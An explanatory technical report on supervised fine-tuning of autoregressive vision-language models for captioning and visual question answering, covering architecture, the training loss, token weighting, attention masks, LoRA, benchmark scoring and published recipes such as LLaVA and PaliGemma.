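# Supervised fine-tuning of autoregressive vision-language models for captioning and visual question answering

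## How these models turn images into text, and what fine-tuning them means

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and generates text. Most current VLMs are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each based on the image, the prompt and the tokens already written. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains such a model further on inputs paired with the outputs its developers want. Developers use it to make a general model caption photographs, answer questions about them or follow instructions. Whoever supplies the examples has a good deal of control over the model, so SFT also attracts people who want to tamper with it.

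The term VLM also covers other designs. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field into four overlapping families by training method. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, belongs to the contrastive family. It learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors, but it does not generate text. Most of the models in this report come from another family, in which developers take a pretrained image network and a pretrained language model and train a mapping between them. This usually takes much less compute than training both from scratch.

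### One photograph, step by step

PaliGemma, a small open model from Google, is a convenient example because Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) chose the simplest version of most parts and describe every part in *PaliGemma*. The model's input might be a photograph of a bus parked beside a tall building.

The software first resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. The vision encoder, a neural network, divides it into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and turns them into a sequence of feature vectors, one per patch. Its layers then mix information between the patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) says the resulting vectors capture both local detail and global structure. For example, the vector for a patch of yellow paint can also carry the information that the paint is on a bus. PaliGemma's encoder, SigLIP, comes from CLIP-style training on images and captions, so its features already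 relate to things people mention when they describe pictures.

The encoder outputs 256 vectors, which the language model cannot use yet because they differ in length and meaning from its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens in its vocabulary. A small network called the connector (also projector, adapter or merger) maps the encoder's vectors into the embedding space. In the first version of LLaVA, an early open visual assistant, the connector was a single matrix. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, write the mapping as H = W · Z, where Z holds the image features, W is the trainable matrix and H holds the mapped features, or visual tokens. PaliGemma also uses one linear layer. Many newer models use two layers with a nonlinearity between them.

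Visual tokens take up places in the input sequence, but they are not words and have no entry in the model's vocabulary. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, a widely used open model from Alibaba, enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". PaliGemma's sequence starts with the 256 visual tokens, followed by the prompt, a separator, and room for the answer.

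Now the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the first token of the answer. A decoding rule picks one, perhaps "A". The software appends it and runs the model again, which yields "large", then "bus", and so on until the model produces an end marker. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, give the general form. With v for the visual tokens, x for the prompt tokens and y for the answer tokens:

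p(y₀, …, yₙ | v, x) = p(y₀ | v, x) · p(y₁ | v, x, y₀) · … · p(yₙ | v, x, y₀, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on the image and on any text the model has already produced. If the model writes "train" instead of "bus", the rest of the caption will tend to describe a train. Plain decoding has no step for correcting earlier tokens.

Models differ in several ways that affect what fine-tuning can achieve, including the number of visual tokens. ZAYA1-VL-8B, following Qwen2.5-VL, keeps roughly the image's original shape, cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each block of four patches into one visual token. A 448-by-448 image therefore gives 1,024 patches and 256 tokens, and a bigger image gives more. PaliGemma comes in fixed sizes with 256, 1,024 or 4,096 visual tokens. The choice hardly matters for captions of ordinary photographs, but when Beyer and colleagues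 fine-tuned the model on questions about scanned documents, it scored 43.7 at the smallest size and 84.8 at the largest. Fine-tuning can't bring back print that resizing has blurred away. Sharper images explain only part of the gain, though, because the model kept about half of it when given the longer token sequence but a blurred image.

Models also differ in which tokens can use information from which others. Language models normally process text from left to right, so a token has access only to what came before it. In an image, that rule prevents the top-left patches from using anything further down, which Shapourian and colleagues consider a poor fit because patches have no natural reading order. PaliGemma applies the rule to the answer but not to the image or prompt, so its visual tokens can change with the question. In the developers' comparison, the left-to-right versions did clearly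 worse.

Some models take in the image differently. Flamingo, from DeepMind, keeps visual features out of the text sequence and gives the language model extra layers that attend to them. Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, puts visual tokens in the sequence and also adds features from three layers of the vision encoder to the language model's first three layers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

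### Captioning and question answering as one operation

Image captioning means describing a picture in a sentence or so. Visual question answering (VQA) means answering a question about a picture in ordinary language. Researchers used to build separate systems for the two tasks. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended form of visual question answering, but its model chose from the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data instead of writing its own. Those covered about 83% of the training answers, and the model could not correctly answer a question whose answer was missing from the list.

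An autoregressive VLM has no such list. When PaliGemma is given the bus photograph and the prompt "caption en" (caption in English), it writes a caption. If the prompt is instead "answer en what color is the bus?", it writes a word. It uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same computation in both cases.

The training examples can therefore share a format as well. An SFT example consists of an image, a prompt and the wanted answer. The bus photograph might supply two of them:

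- the photograph, "caption en", and "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building."
- the photograph, "answer en what color is the bus?", and "yellow"

Training replaces the text the model would otherwise generate with the desired answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable given the image and the prompt.

People use this format for both visual instruction tuning and task transfer. Visual instruction tuning is SFT on a broad mixture of images, instructions and responses to produce a general assistant, while task transfer is SFT on one task's examples to produce a specialist. Liu and colleagues did both with LLaVA, using the same training objective. They tuned one version on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises to make a chatbot, and another on a set of science questions. Beyer and colleagues built PaliGemma mainly for transfer, but also released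 a "mix" version tuned on several tasks together, which they describe as a step towards instruction tuning but not instruction tuning itself.

A specialist model may score very well on its benchmark but be of little use for anything else, and a good assistant may score badly because it answers in full sentences. Neither score is therefore a general measure of how well the model interprets images.

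### COCO captions, VQAv2 and how they are scored

Two datasets appear in nearly all of this research. COCO Captions uses everyday photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid online workers to write five captions for each image, which gave 413,915 captions for the 82,783 training images. They told the workers to describe the important parts of the scene, use at least eight words, and avoid starting with "There is" or giving people proper names. A model fine-tuned on COCO learns this style along with the content.

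The usual score for captions is CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed to measure how well a caption matches the way most people describe an image. It breaks the model's caption and the human captions into sequences of one to four words. Each sequence gets a weight that rises with its frequency in the caption and falls with the number of images whose captions contain it. A phrase that occurs in the captions of every image has a weight of zero, while one used only for buses has a high weight. The score is the average similarity between the model's caption and each human caption, calculated from these weights. The version in the COCO evaluation software, CIDEr-D, also limits the credit for repeated words and penalises captions much longer or shorter than the human ones, so that captions people would judge poor are less likely to score highly.

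Papers usually multiply CIDEr scores by 100. When Chen and colleagues scored one extra human caption per image against five others, the human captions got 85.4 on this scale. PaliGemma, fine-tuned on COCO, gets 141.9 at its smallest image size. The two figures come from different sets of images, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. CIDEr rewards typical phrasing, which a model learns from hundreds of thousands of captions, whereas one person's caption has that person's quirks. The higher score therefore does not mean that the model describes pictures better than people do. Vedantam and colleagues saw this problem from the start, writing that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like."

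The standard question-answering dataset is VQAv2. For the original version, Agrawal and colleagues collected three questions for each of 204,721 COCO images, and ten people answered each question. Many questions were easy to guess without the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. To fix this in VQAv2, they showed workers a question, its answer and 24 similar images, and asked them to pick an image for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. A model that ignores the image must answer wrongly for at least one of the two images.

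VQAv2 has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. A model that received only the question scored 48.2% on the old data and 41.4% on the new, and the winner of the 2016 VQA competition fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. The new data only partly fixed the problem. Workers could find no suitable second image for 22% of the questions, and a question-only model retrained on the new data still reached 43.0%. A model can therefore score well above zero on VQAv2 without seeing the image, and some of what fine-tuning teaches may be the habits of the people who wrote the questions.

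Scoring relies on the ten human answers:

accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave the answer / 3, 1)

Suppose eight people called the bus orange and two called it yellow. "Orange" scores 1, and "yellow" scores 2/3, or 0.67. The official software gives "yellow" 0.60 because, as VQA's *Results Format Overview* explains, it averages over all ten ways of leaving one annotator out. "Yellow" scores 2/3 in the eight groups that contain both of its votes and 1/3 in the two that contain only one.

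Before matching, the software puts everything in lower case, removes articles and turns number words into digits. The match must then be exact, so "The bus is yellow" becomes "bus is yellow" and scores nothing, even if all ten people said "yellow". This rule suits most of the data, since the annotators were told to answer with a brief phrase and 89% of the answers are single words. But a model can gain many points from SFT by learning to be brief. Exact matching also limits human scores. On the original dataset, human answers reached 83.3% overall, with over 95% on yes/no questions and much less on the rest, where people often chose different words for the same thing.

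### Where SFT comes in the order of training

Shapourian and colleagues describe the usual training sequence. Developers take an existing vision encoder and language model or, less often, pretrain their own. They then align the two by training the connector, typically on captioned images, while keeping the weights of the encoder and language model frozen, or unchanged. SFT on instructions follows and often updates all the weights. The last stage is often reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training favours those that earn a high reward.

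Large projects insert a long period of joint image-text training between alignment and SFT. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes using 67 billion tokens to align the connector, then about two trillion to train all the weights, then another 100 billion to train on very long inputs. SFT, distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models) and reinforcement learning come after that. The smaller project described in *LoopVL* (2026) used 16.81 billion tokens for SFT and 0.006 billion for reinforcement learning. These figures measure dataset size, not compute, because in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the text it learns from.

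Joint training and SFT overlap. Qwen3-VL's joint training already includes question answering, and PaliGemma's includes captions and machine-generated questions in the same prompt-and-answer format as its later fine-tuning. The later step has a narrower purpose. Beyer and colleagues suspect that a well-prepared model mostly has to recognise which of its existing skills the new task requires and learn the form of the output. This is an intuition about one model, but it is plausible and would explain why fine-tuning runs can be so short.

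A model can go through SFT again after its developer has released it. *Read Before You Use* (2026) starts from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL models with four and eight billion parameters, applies SFT with 6,722 examples, and then applies reinforcement learning. The encoder and connector stay frozen, and the language model changes only through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. Full fine-tuning instead updates all the weights of the components being trained. Outside teams typically use a few thousand examples and LoRA, which is very different from the developer's own SFT stage.

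The newest large models are moving away from combining separately pretrained parts. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pretraining as training a single model from scratch on mixed images and text. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists recent Chinese models that include images in base training, including Kimi K3, whose vision encoder learned from scratch by next-token prediction. Some research models have no pretrained encoder. The one in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) turns image patches into vectors with a single layer. When PaliGemma's developers tried something similar, the model worked but performed much worse than the version with an encoder, though it had seen far fewer images. SFT carries over to these designs without much change, because the model still receives images as vectors and generates answers as tokens. Advice about freezing the encoder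 carries over less well, and it doesn't apply to models without one.

The evidence about SFT comes in several kinds, some stronger than others. Some conclusions are derived from the training objective. These hold wherever that objective is used, but they rarely give the size of an effect. Developers' reports describe recipes that produced working models, but usually include little about the alternatives. Controlled experiments, which change one thing and hold the rest fixed, are the best guide to causes, although most use small models and a handful of benchmarks. Attack and defence tests show what can happen under conditions the researchers chose. Finding out how often those conditions occur in practice requires observing which datasets and weights people download and whether they check them first.

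## What the training objective rewards

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss, which measures how improbable the training answers are under the model. Captioning and question answering use the same formula, and it explains much of what the model learns, including some behaviors that developers do not want.

### The loss on one answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and SFT raises this product for the answers in the dataset. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign makes lower numbers better. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DV-SFT*, also divide by the number of answer tokens, n, which gives a common form of the loss:

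loss = −(1/n) · [log p(y₁ | v, x) + log p(y₂ | v, x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | v, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

As before, v stands for the visual tokens, x for the prompt and y for the answer.

Suppose the training example is the bus photograph, the question about its colour, and the answer "yellow". If "yellow" is one token, the model is trained on two answer tokens, "yellow" and the end marker. If the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.25 and then the end marker 0.8, the losses are −log 0.25 = 1.39 and −log 0.8 = 0.22, with a mean of 0.80. Training on the end marker teaches the model to stop after one word, which matters a lot when scoring requires an exact match.

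Each training step changes the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus one if the token is correct. With the correct token "yellow" at 0.25, the step pushes its score up with a strength of 0.75 and pushes the other tokens' scores down by the same total. If "orange" has a probability of 0.5, it receives two thirds of the downward push, while "purple" at 0.01 receives almost none. Orange is pushed down more even though it describes the bus much better than purple, because the push on an incorrect token depends only on its probability and not on how wrong it is.

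This matters more when some mistakes are more serious than others. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss for a chest X-ray model does not account for whether a report is clinically useful. The model in that paper also marks abnormalities by writing the coordinates of a box. Because the loss compares the digits, a box that is one pixel off can increase the loss as much as a box on the wrong lung.

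This loss is usually called cross-entropy because, as *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* explains, training minimises the cross-entropy between the model and the distribution of the data. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training examples. If the training data include all ten answers about the bus from the scoring example (eight "orange", two "yellow"), the model minimises the loss by giving "orange" a probability of 0.8 and "yellow" 0.2. The average loss on that word is then 0.50, and more training can't reduce it because the input is the same each time. For captions, the loss similarly favours the wording that most people would use, which CIDEr also rewards. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true or who wrote it, so poisoned examples count the same as honest ones.

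### Long answers and short ones

Training software processes examples in batches, so it also needs a rule for averaging across answers of different lengths. The simplest rule gives every token equal weight. If a batch contains a 20-token caption and a two-token answer, the caption then accounts for 20 of the 22 tokens, or 91% of the loss. The alternative is to average within each answer first, so that both examples count equally. *Youtu-VL 2.0* covers both rules with one formula, in which an answer with n tokens gets a total weight proportional to n raised to the power α:

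| Rule | Caption's share | Short answer's share | Weight of one short-answer token relative to one caption token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens (α = 1) | 91% | 9% | 1 |
| Square root (α = ½) | 76% | 24% | 3.2 |
| Equal examples (α = 0) | 50% | 50% | 10 |

None of these weighting rules is neutral. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) describes a model that generates text by a different method but faces the same problem, because answer lengths in its training data differ by a factor of up to 100. It says that weighting tokens equally lets long examples dominate, while weighting examples equally encourages brevity, and it settles on a square-root rule. Papers are not always clear about which rule they use. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls its loss "token-averaged", but its formula averages within each answer first, which weights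 examples equally.

In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on both multiple-choice questions with one-token answers and video captions of more than 4,000 tokens. Even if the captions are rarely sampled, they can make up most of the tokens in the loss, and short answers can get worse. To address this, the researchers gave video captions a fixed weight of 0.1 and pointing tasks 0.2. Most other examples got a weight of 4/√n, where n is the number of answer tokens, so a one-token answer gets 4 and a 1,600-token answer gets 0.1. The team reports that the weighting improved performance.

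*Youtu-VL 2.0* gives a more detailed comparison, though from the last stage of pretraining rather than SFT. Two versions of the model were each trained on 100 billion tokens, one weighting all tokens equally and the other using the square-root rule. The square-root version averaged 62.54 on vision-language benchmarks, against 61.81 for the other. Nearly all of the gain came from grounding (locating things in an image), which rose by 3.93 points. No other vision-language category changed by more than 0.25. Grounding answers are usually short, which is consistent with the arithmetic, but the comparison did not isolate which lengths were responsible.

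The same problem can arise within a single response when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before a short final answer, but benchmarks score only the answer. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) argues that weighting all tokens equally may favour fluent reasoning over correct answers. It proposes computing separate losses for the reasoning and the answer, and gradually shifting the weighting between them during training.

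### Which tokens carry a loss and which tokens they can use

Most SFT computes the loss only on the answer tokens. The user will supply the image and the prompt, so the model never has to generate them. Many prompts are also fixed phrases such as "caption en", and learning to predict those teaches the model nothing about the image.

A separate setting, the attention mask, controls which positions can pass information to which others. In each layer of the language model, position i takes information from position j according to a score. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) writes the fully causal, or left-to-right, version as follows:

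sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise

Here q and k are vectors that the layer computes for each position, and d is their length. A score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero, so no position receives information from later ones. Answer tokens need this rule during training because the model could otherwise predict each word by copying it from the next position, and the loss would fall to almost nothing while the model learned nothing useful.

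Image and prompt tokens don't need causal masking if they carry no loss, so PaliGemma lets them attend to each other in both directions and applies a causal mask only to the answer. *LoopVL* does the same. Molmo2 lets visual tokens attend to each other in both directions, even across images.

*From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) tested how much the causal mask degrades the model's internal representation of each patch by checking how well that representation predicts what the patch shows. A two-way mask raised accuracy at the first patch by 14.35 percentage points, and the advantage shrank for later patches. The effect on the whole image depended on the vision encoder. The best overlap score rose by 0.42 points with CLIP, and from 35.39 to 41.26 with SigLIP, the type of encoder PaliGemma uses. Most encoders already mix information between patches before the language model receives them, which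 may be why the overall gain is sometimes small.

Beyer and colleagues found that switching only the prompt to causal attention lowered PaliGemma's scores. Each version trained on 100 million pretraining examples, a tenth of the full run, before fine-tuning on the usual set of tasks. They also tried adding a loss on the prompt, which trains the model to predict the question from the image. This could have provided more training signal, but it clearly lowered the average score too. Because the versions already differed in pretraining, these results do not show the effect of changing the mask or the loss only for fine-tuning. Changing the mask at that point could even lower performance, since the weights have adapted to the old one.

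### Training on correct prefixes

During training, the model predicts each answer token from the correct tokens before it. For the caption "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building," the model is trained to predict "sitting" after "A large bus", even if it would have generated "train" instead of "bus". This method, called teacher forcing, is efficient because the software can compute the loss at every position in one pass.

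At generation time, a model that has written "train" must continue from wording that appears in none of the training captions for this photograph. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. It matters more for long answers. If each token has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a two-token answer contains an error about 4% of the time, and a 20-token caption about 33% of the time.

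*Better Supervised Fine-tuning for VQA* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), where "VQA" means video quality assessment, uses a similar argument to choose the form of its labels. Its model rates videos, and a rating of "3.5" takes three tokens, so the paper replaces decimals with whole numbers to leave fewer steps at which an error could start. The arithmetic doesn't show how much harm the mismatch does in practice, however. A model trained on a lot of imperfect text may recover quite well from its own mistakes, and the loss doesn't measure that.

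### How the loss reaches the image and the weights

Visual tokens have no correct next word, so ordinary SFT computes no loss on them. They improve only because the answer depends on them. The error signal starts at the answer tokens and travels back through the language model to the visual tokens, then through the connector to the encoder. It passes through frozen parts without changing their weights.

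The incentive to use the image weakens when the model can guess the answer from the question. In the original VQA dataset, always answering "yes" to "Do you see a" questions scores 87%. If that score is taken as the share of these questions whose answer is "yes", a model that ignores the image and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.87 has an average loss of 0.39. Using the image can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 0.39. If the answers were split evenly between "yes" and "no", the maximum reduction would be 0.69. Balancing a dataset, as VQAv2 does, therefore strengthens the incentive to use the image as well as making the test fairer.

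Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, measure this reliance on the image. They compute the log-probability of the correct answer with the real image, then again with random noise in its place, and take the difference. If the difference is near zero, the image contributed little to the answer.

The model still learns a lot from the indirect signal. Zhao and colleagues looked at the words that Qwen3-VL-2B ranks highest at its visual token positions, where it never has to generate text. On an image of printed text, these words roughly matched the words in the corresponding patches.

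The loss also leaves open which weights should change. With LoRA, the correction to a fixed weight matrix W is a scaled product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

The rank, r, is the width of the thin matrices. The constant α (unrelated to the α in the averaging rule) sets the size of the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16. Together they contain 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 in W. B normally starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

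LoRA minimises the same loss but restricts how the weights can change. A reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, and B turns those into a change in the 4,096 outputs. The correction at each layer can therefore depend on only 16 features of the input, which are learned in training. Whether 16 is enough depends on the task. Qian and colleagues raised the rank from 32 to 128 on a seven-billion-parameter model, and its score rose from 0.614 to 0.642. However, they kept α at 32, so under the usual scaling the multiplier α/r fell from 1 to 0.25, and the higher rank may not explain the whole gain.

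### Tests of altered objectives

The formula shows which answers lower the loss, but many different sets of weights can produce the same answers on the training examples. With one set, the model might identify a bus's colour from the image, while with another it might answer "yellow" because most buses in the dataset are yellow. We can't derive from the formula which set training will reach, or how much a lower loss will raise benchmark scores. Several teams have changed the objective and measured the results.

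Zhao and colleagues added a separate loss for visual tokens. This loss requires a correct word for each patch, which is hard to define for a photograph but easy for a scanned page, where it can be the word printed there. They labeled existing documents with text-recognition software and rendered plain text as images with each word aligned to the patch grid. Between 7% and 31% of the visual tokens in each dataset received a label. The new loss had a weight of only 0.002 relative to the ordinary loss.

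On the three tasks it was trained on, the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 79.95 before fine-tuning, 84.06 after ordinary SFT and 84.47 with the extra loss. On four other tasks, the extra loss raised the average from 75.45 to 75.86. The eight-billion-parameter model gained less. The extra loss helped most, by 0.95 points on the other tasks, when the team attached a vision encoder to a language model that had never received images. Direct supervision seems to help most when the model has had little training on the indirect signal, but every average gain over ordinary SFT was below one point.

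*Autoregressive Semantic Visual Reconstruction Helps VLMs Understand Better* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained the model to predict the image itself. A separate network converts each picture into a sequence of codes, and the model learns to predict the next code as if it were a word. Codes that preserve the picture's appearance lowered the average over 14 benchmarks from 46.8 to 45.0, while codes from a network trained to match images with text raised it. The paper reports the new average as 51.3, but the 14 scores in its table average 49.8, so the gain is 3.0 points rather than 4.5. Nearly a quarter of the gain comes from one test of hallucination (describing things that are not there).

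Two further results make this less promising as a change to SFT. When the team added the image loss only during instruction tuning, and not during the earlier alignment stage, the average was 45.7, below the baseline. When they used two million examples in each stage, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points, apparently because more ordinary data provides much of the same benefit as the extra loss.

Zhou and colleagues added a loss on the instruction, so the model also learns to predict which question someone might ask about a picture. They excluded stock phrases from this loss, such as the words that specify the answer format. Across five models, the added loss raised the paper's measures of general question answering by 0.2% to 1.5% and of captioning by 11.5% to 17.6%.

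The effect on captioning was less uniform than the average suggests. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, CIDEr fell slightly on COCO, from 115.2 to 114.5, but rose from 34.2 to 56.2 on RefCOCO, where the descriptions pick out particular objects. A newer LLaVA model improved from 100.0 to 139.2 on COCO, but it started lower than the older models, so the method may partly have made up for a weak baseline.

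These gains appear to contradict the PaliGemma result. Stock phrases explain some of the difference. In Zhou and colleagues' smallest model, a loss on the full instruction improved scores on eight benchmarks by an average of 6%, and removing the stock phrases raised this to 11%. But even the full instruction helped, so there must be other causes. PaliGemma has to give up its two-way mask on the prompt to learn to predict it, whereas LLaVA's language model is already causal. PaliGemma's developers also applied the loss throughout a long pretraining run, while Zhou and colleagues applied it only in fine-tuning. Given these differences, neither result can be assumed to hold in the other's setting.

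Qian and colleagues instead removed tokens from the loss. They multiplied human video ratings by ten to get whole numbers from 10 to 50, then applied the loss only to the two digits. The score, an average of two correlations with human ratings, was 0.18 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after SFT on decimal ratings. Whole numbers raised it to 0.63, and the digits-only loss raised it to 0.64. With about 500 test videos, the last gain is too small to rely on. The digits-only loss also still compares strings, so it doesn't account for how close two numbers are. If the correct rating is 40, an answer of 39 gets both digits wrong, while an answer of 49 gets the first one right.

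## The recipes developers have published

Most developers keep the ordinary loss and focus on which parts of the model to train, on how much data, and in what order. Their published recipes take two approaches. Visual instruction tuning started with LLaVA in 2023. Task transfer, represented here by PaliGemma, leaves most of the visual learning to the stages before SFT.

Three settings appear in nearly every recipe. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. The batch size is the number of examples that contribute to one update. The number of epochs is the number of passes through the dataset.

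### Assistants: LLaVA and its successors

LLaVA connects a pretrained CLIP vision encoder to Vicuna, an open chat model. The connector between them is new, so its output is at first unlike anything the language model was trained on. Liu and colleagues therefore train the connector first, keeping the encoder and language model frozen. They took 595,000 captioned images from the web, paired each with a randomly chosen instruction to describe the image briefly, and used the original caption as the target answer. They train for one epoch with a batch size of 128, which takes about 4,600 updates, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻³. Because only the connector is updated, the loss can fall only if it learns to produce vectors that lead the language model to the right caption.

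In the second stage the encoder stays frozen, while the connector and the language model train together at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a hundredth of the rate in the first stage. The chatbot trains on the 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises for three epochs with a batch size of 32, or about 14,800 updates. GPT-4 wrote these examples without access to the images. Liu and colleagues gave it COCO captions and lists of objects with their coordinates, plus a few hand-written examples of the output they wanted. This produced a large dataset cheaply, but any detail missing from the captions and coordinates, such as the colour of a car, could only be a guess.

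LLaVA-1.5 followed the same year. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the single-matrix connector with a two-layer one, raised the image size to 336 by 336 pixels and added question-answering datasets to the SFT mixture. Their settings became the usual starting point for academic work:

| | Alignment | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Parts trained | Connector | Connector and language model |
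| Examples | 558,000 | 665,000 |
| Epochs | 1 | 1 |
| Batch size | 256 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Updates (calculated) | about 2,200 | about 5,200 |
| Time on eight A100 GPUs | about 6 hours | about 20 hours |

In both stages the learning rate rises from near zero over the first 3% of updates (the warm-up) and then falls along a cosine curve. The optimiser is AdamW, a standard method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

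The 665,000 SFT examples include the original 158,000, along with 40,000 text-only conversations. Most of the rest come from academic datasets for answering questions, reading text in images and locating objects. The team merged all the questions about one image into a single conversation so that the model processes the image once for several answers. The 83,000 examples from VQAv2 therefore contain many more than 83,000 questions. On VQAv2's test images, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 78.5 and the 13-billion-parameter model scores 80.0.

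Liu and colleagues say these settings match the original LLaVA's except for the connector's learning rate, which they halved. However, the original paper gives smaller batches and three epochs of SFT, which makes almost three times as many updates. For reproducing either model, the listed numbers are more reliable than this description.

All of LLaVA-1.5's training took about 26 hours on eight GPUs, or 208 GPU-hours. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), a community project, reuses LLaVA-1.5's 558,000 alignment examples, then adds a middle stage that trains all the weights on 85 million captioned images. SFT then uses 22 million instruction examples, 33 times as many as LLaVA-1.5 used, plus FineVision, another open collection. The encoder remains trainable during SFT as well.

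The middle stage alone ran for 3.7 days on 128 A800 GPUs, which are similar to the A100. It took about 11,400 GPU-hours, or 55 times the total for training LLaVA-1.5. At $1.41 per GPU-hour, this stage would use up the project's entire stated budget of $16,000, so that figure either is based on very cheap hardware or excludes some costs. The developers credit much of the model's performance to this stage and argue that enlarging its data can replace more complicated training schemes.

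By 2026 even a small model could have a very large SFT set. *LoopVL* describes a one-billion-parameter model that applies the same layers repeatedly. Its 16.81 billion SFT tokens divide as follows:

- 13 billion from the instruction set of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5
- 3 billion from a companion set on spatial relations
- 0.55 billion from the complete LLaVA-1.5 mixture
- 0.26 billion from a set of reasoning examples

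The entire SFT mixture of LLaVA-1.5, a model at least seven times larger than LoopVL, supplies 3.3% of LoopVL's tokens. LoopVL also inherits settings from LLaVA-1.5. It trains the connector at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻³ with a batch size of 256, and in the middle stage trains the language model at 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 128. The encoder stays frozen.

Researchers also use the old recipe unchanged when they want to study something else. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares language models that read text byte by byte with ones that read word pieces, and turns both into VLMs with "the standard LLaVA recipe". The learning rates, batch sizes, warm-up and single epoch match those of LLaVA-1.5. A fixed recipe makes such comparisons cleaner, but its popularity is weak evidence that the settings are the best available, since most of its users never tried others. Reusing the datasets can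 also carry mistakes in examples from 2023 into models trained in 2026.

### Specialists: PaliGemma

Before SFT, joint image-text training used about half a million examples for LLaVA-1.5 and more than a billion for PaliGemma. Beyer and colleagues trained all of PaliGemma's weights on one billion examples at 224 by 224 pixels, then on 50 million at 448 by 448 and 10 million at 896 by 896. The first stage took almost three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, whereas transferring the finished model to one task takes between 20 minutes and 10 hours on a much smaller system.

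The transfer to COCO captioning shows the full procedure:

1. The training set has 113,287 images with five captions each. This is more than COCO's official 82,783 training images because researchers customarily add most of the validation images. Every prompt is "caption en".
2. The encoder, the connector and the language model all train.
3. Training runs for five epochs with a batch size of 256. If an epoch uses each image once, that makes about 2,200 updates, and if it covers every caption, about 11,000.
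4. The learning rate warms up to 1 × 10⁻⁵ and then falls to zero along a cosine curve. A very small weight decay (10⁻⁶) pulls the weights slightly towards zero. The team uses neither dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, nor label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to wrong tokens.
5. At test time the model generates captions by beam search with two beams. At each position the software keeps the two most probable partial captions, where plain decoding would keep one.

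The CIDEr score is 141.9 at the smallest image size, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across five runs, and 144.6 at 448 pixels. The low variation means that repeating the transfer from the released weights should give nearly the same score. The standard deviation doesn't include variation from the choice of settings, which the team made separately for each task using validation data.

For VQAv2, the batch size and learning rate are the same, but the model trains for ten epochs on 658,111 questions, or about 25,700 updates. It scores 83.2 at 224 pixels and 85.6 at 448. The lower score is 4.7 points above that of the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, although PaliGemma has fewer than three billion parameters and received smaller images. Specialisation probably accounts for part of this lead, since PaliGemma's ten epochs were all on VQAv2, while LLaVA-1.5 made one pass through a mixture of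 many datasets that included VQAv2. But PaliGemma also had far more joint training, and the two scores don't show how much each difference contributed.

Image size matters much more for the questions about scanned documents, which come from a dataset called DocVQA. Its score, ANLS, gives partial credit for answers with small spelling differences. Beyer and colleagues used the same 44,812 examples, ten epochs, batch size and learning rate for all three sizes:

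| Image size | Visual tokens | DocVQA | VQAv2 | COCO CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 256 | 43.7 | 83.2 | 141.9 |
| 448 × 448 | 1,024 | 78.0 | 85.6 | 144.6 |
| 896 × 896 | 4,096 | 84.8 | – | – |

Doubling the image's width and height adds 34.3 points on documents, and doubling them again adds 6.8. Each doubling quadruples the number of visual tokens, so the middle size may offer a better tradeoff between accuracy and token count for many document tasks.

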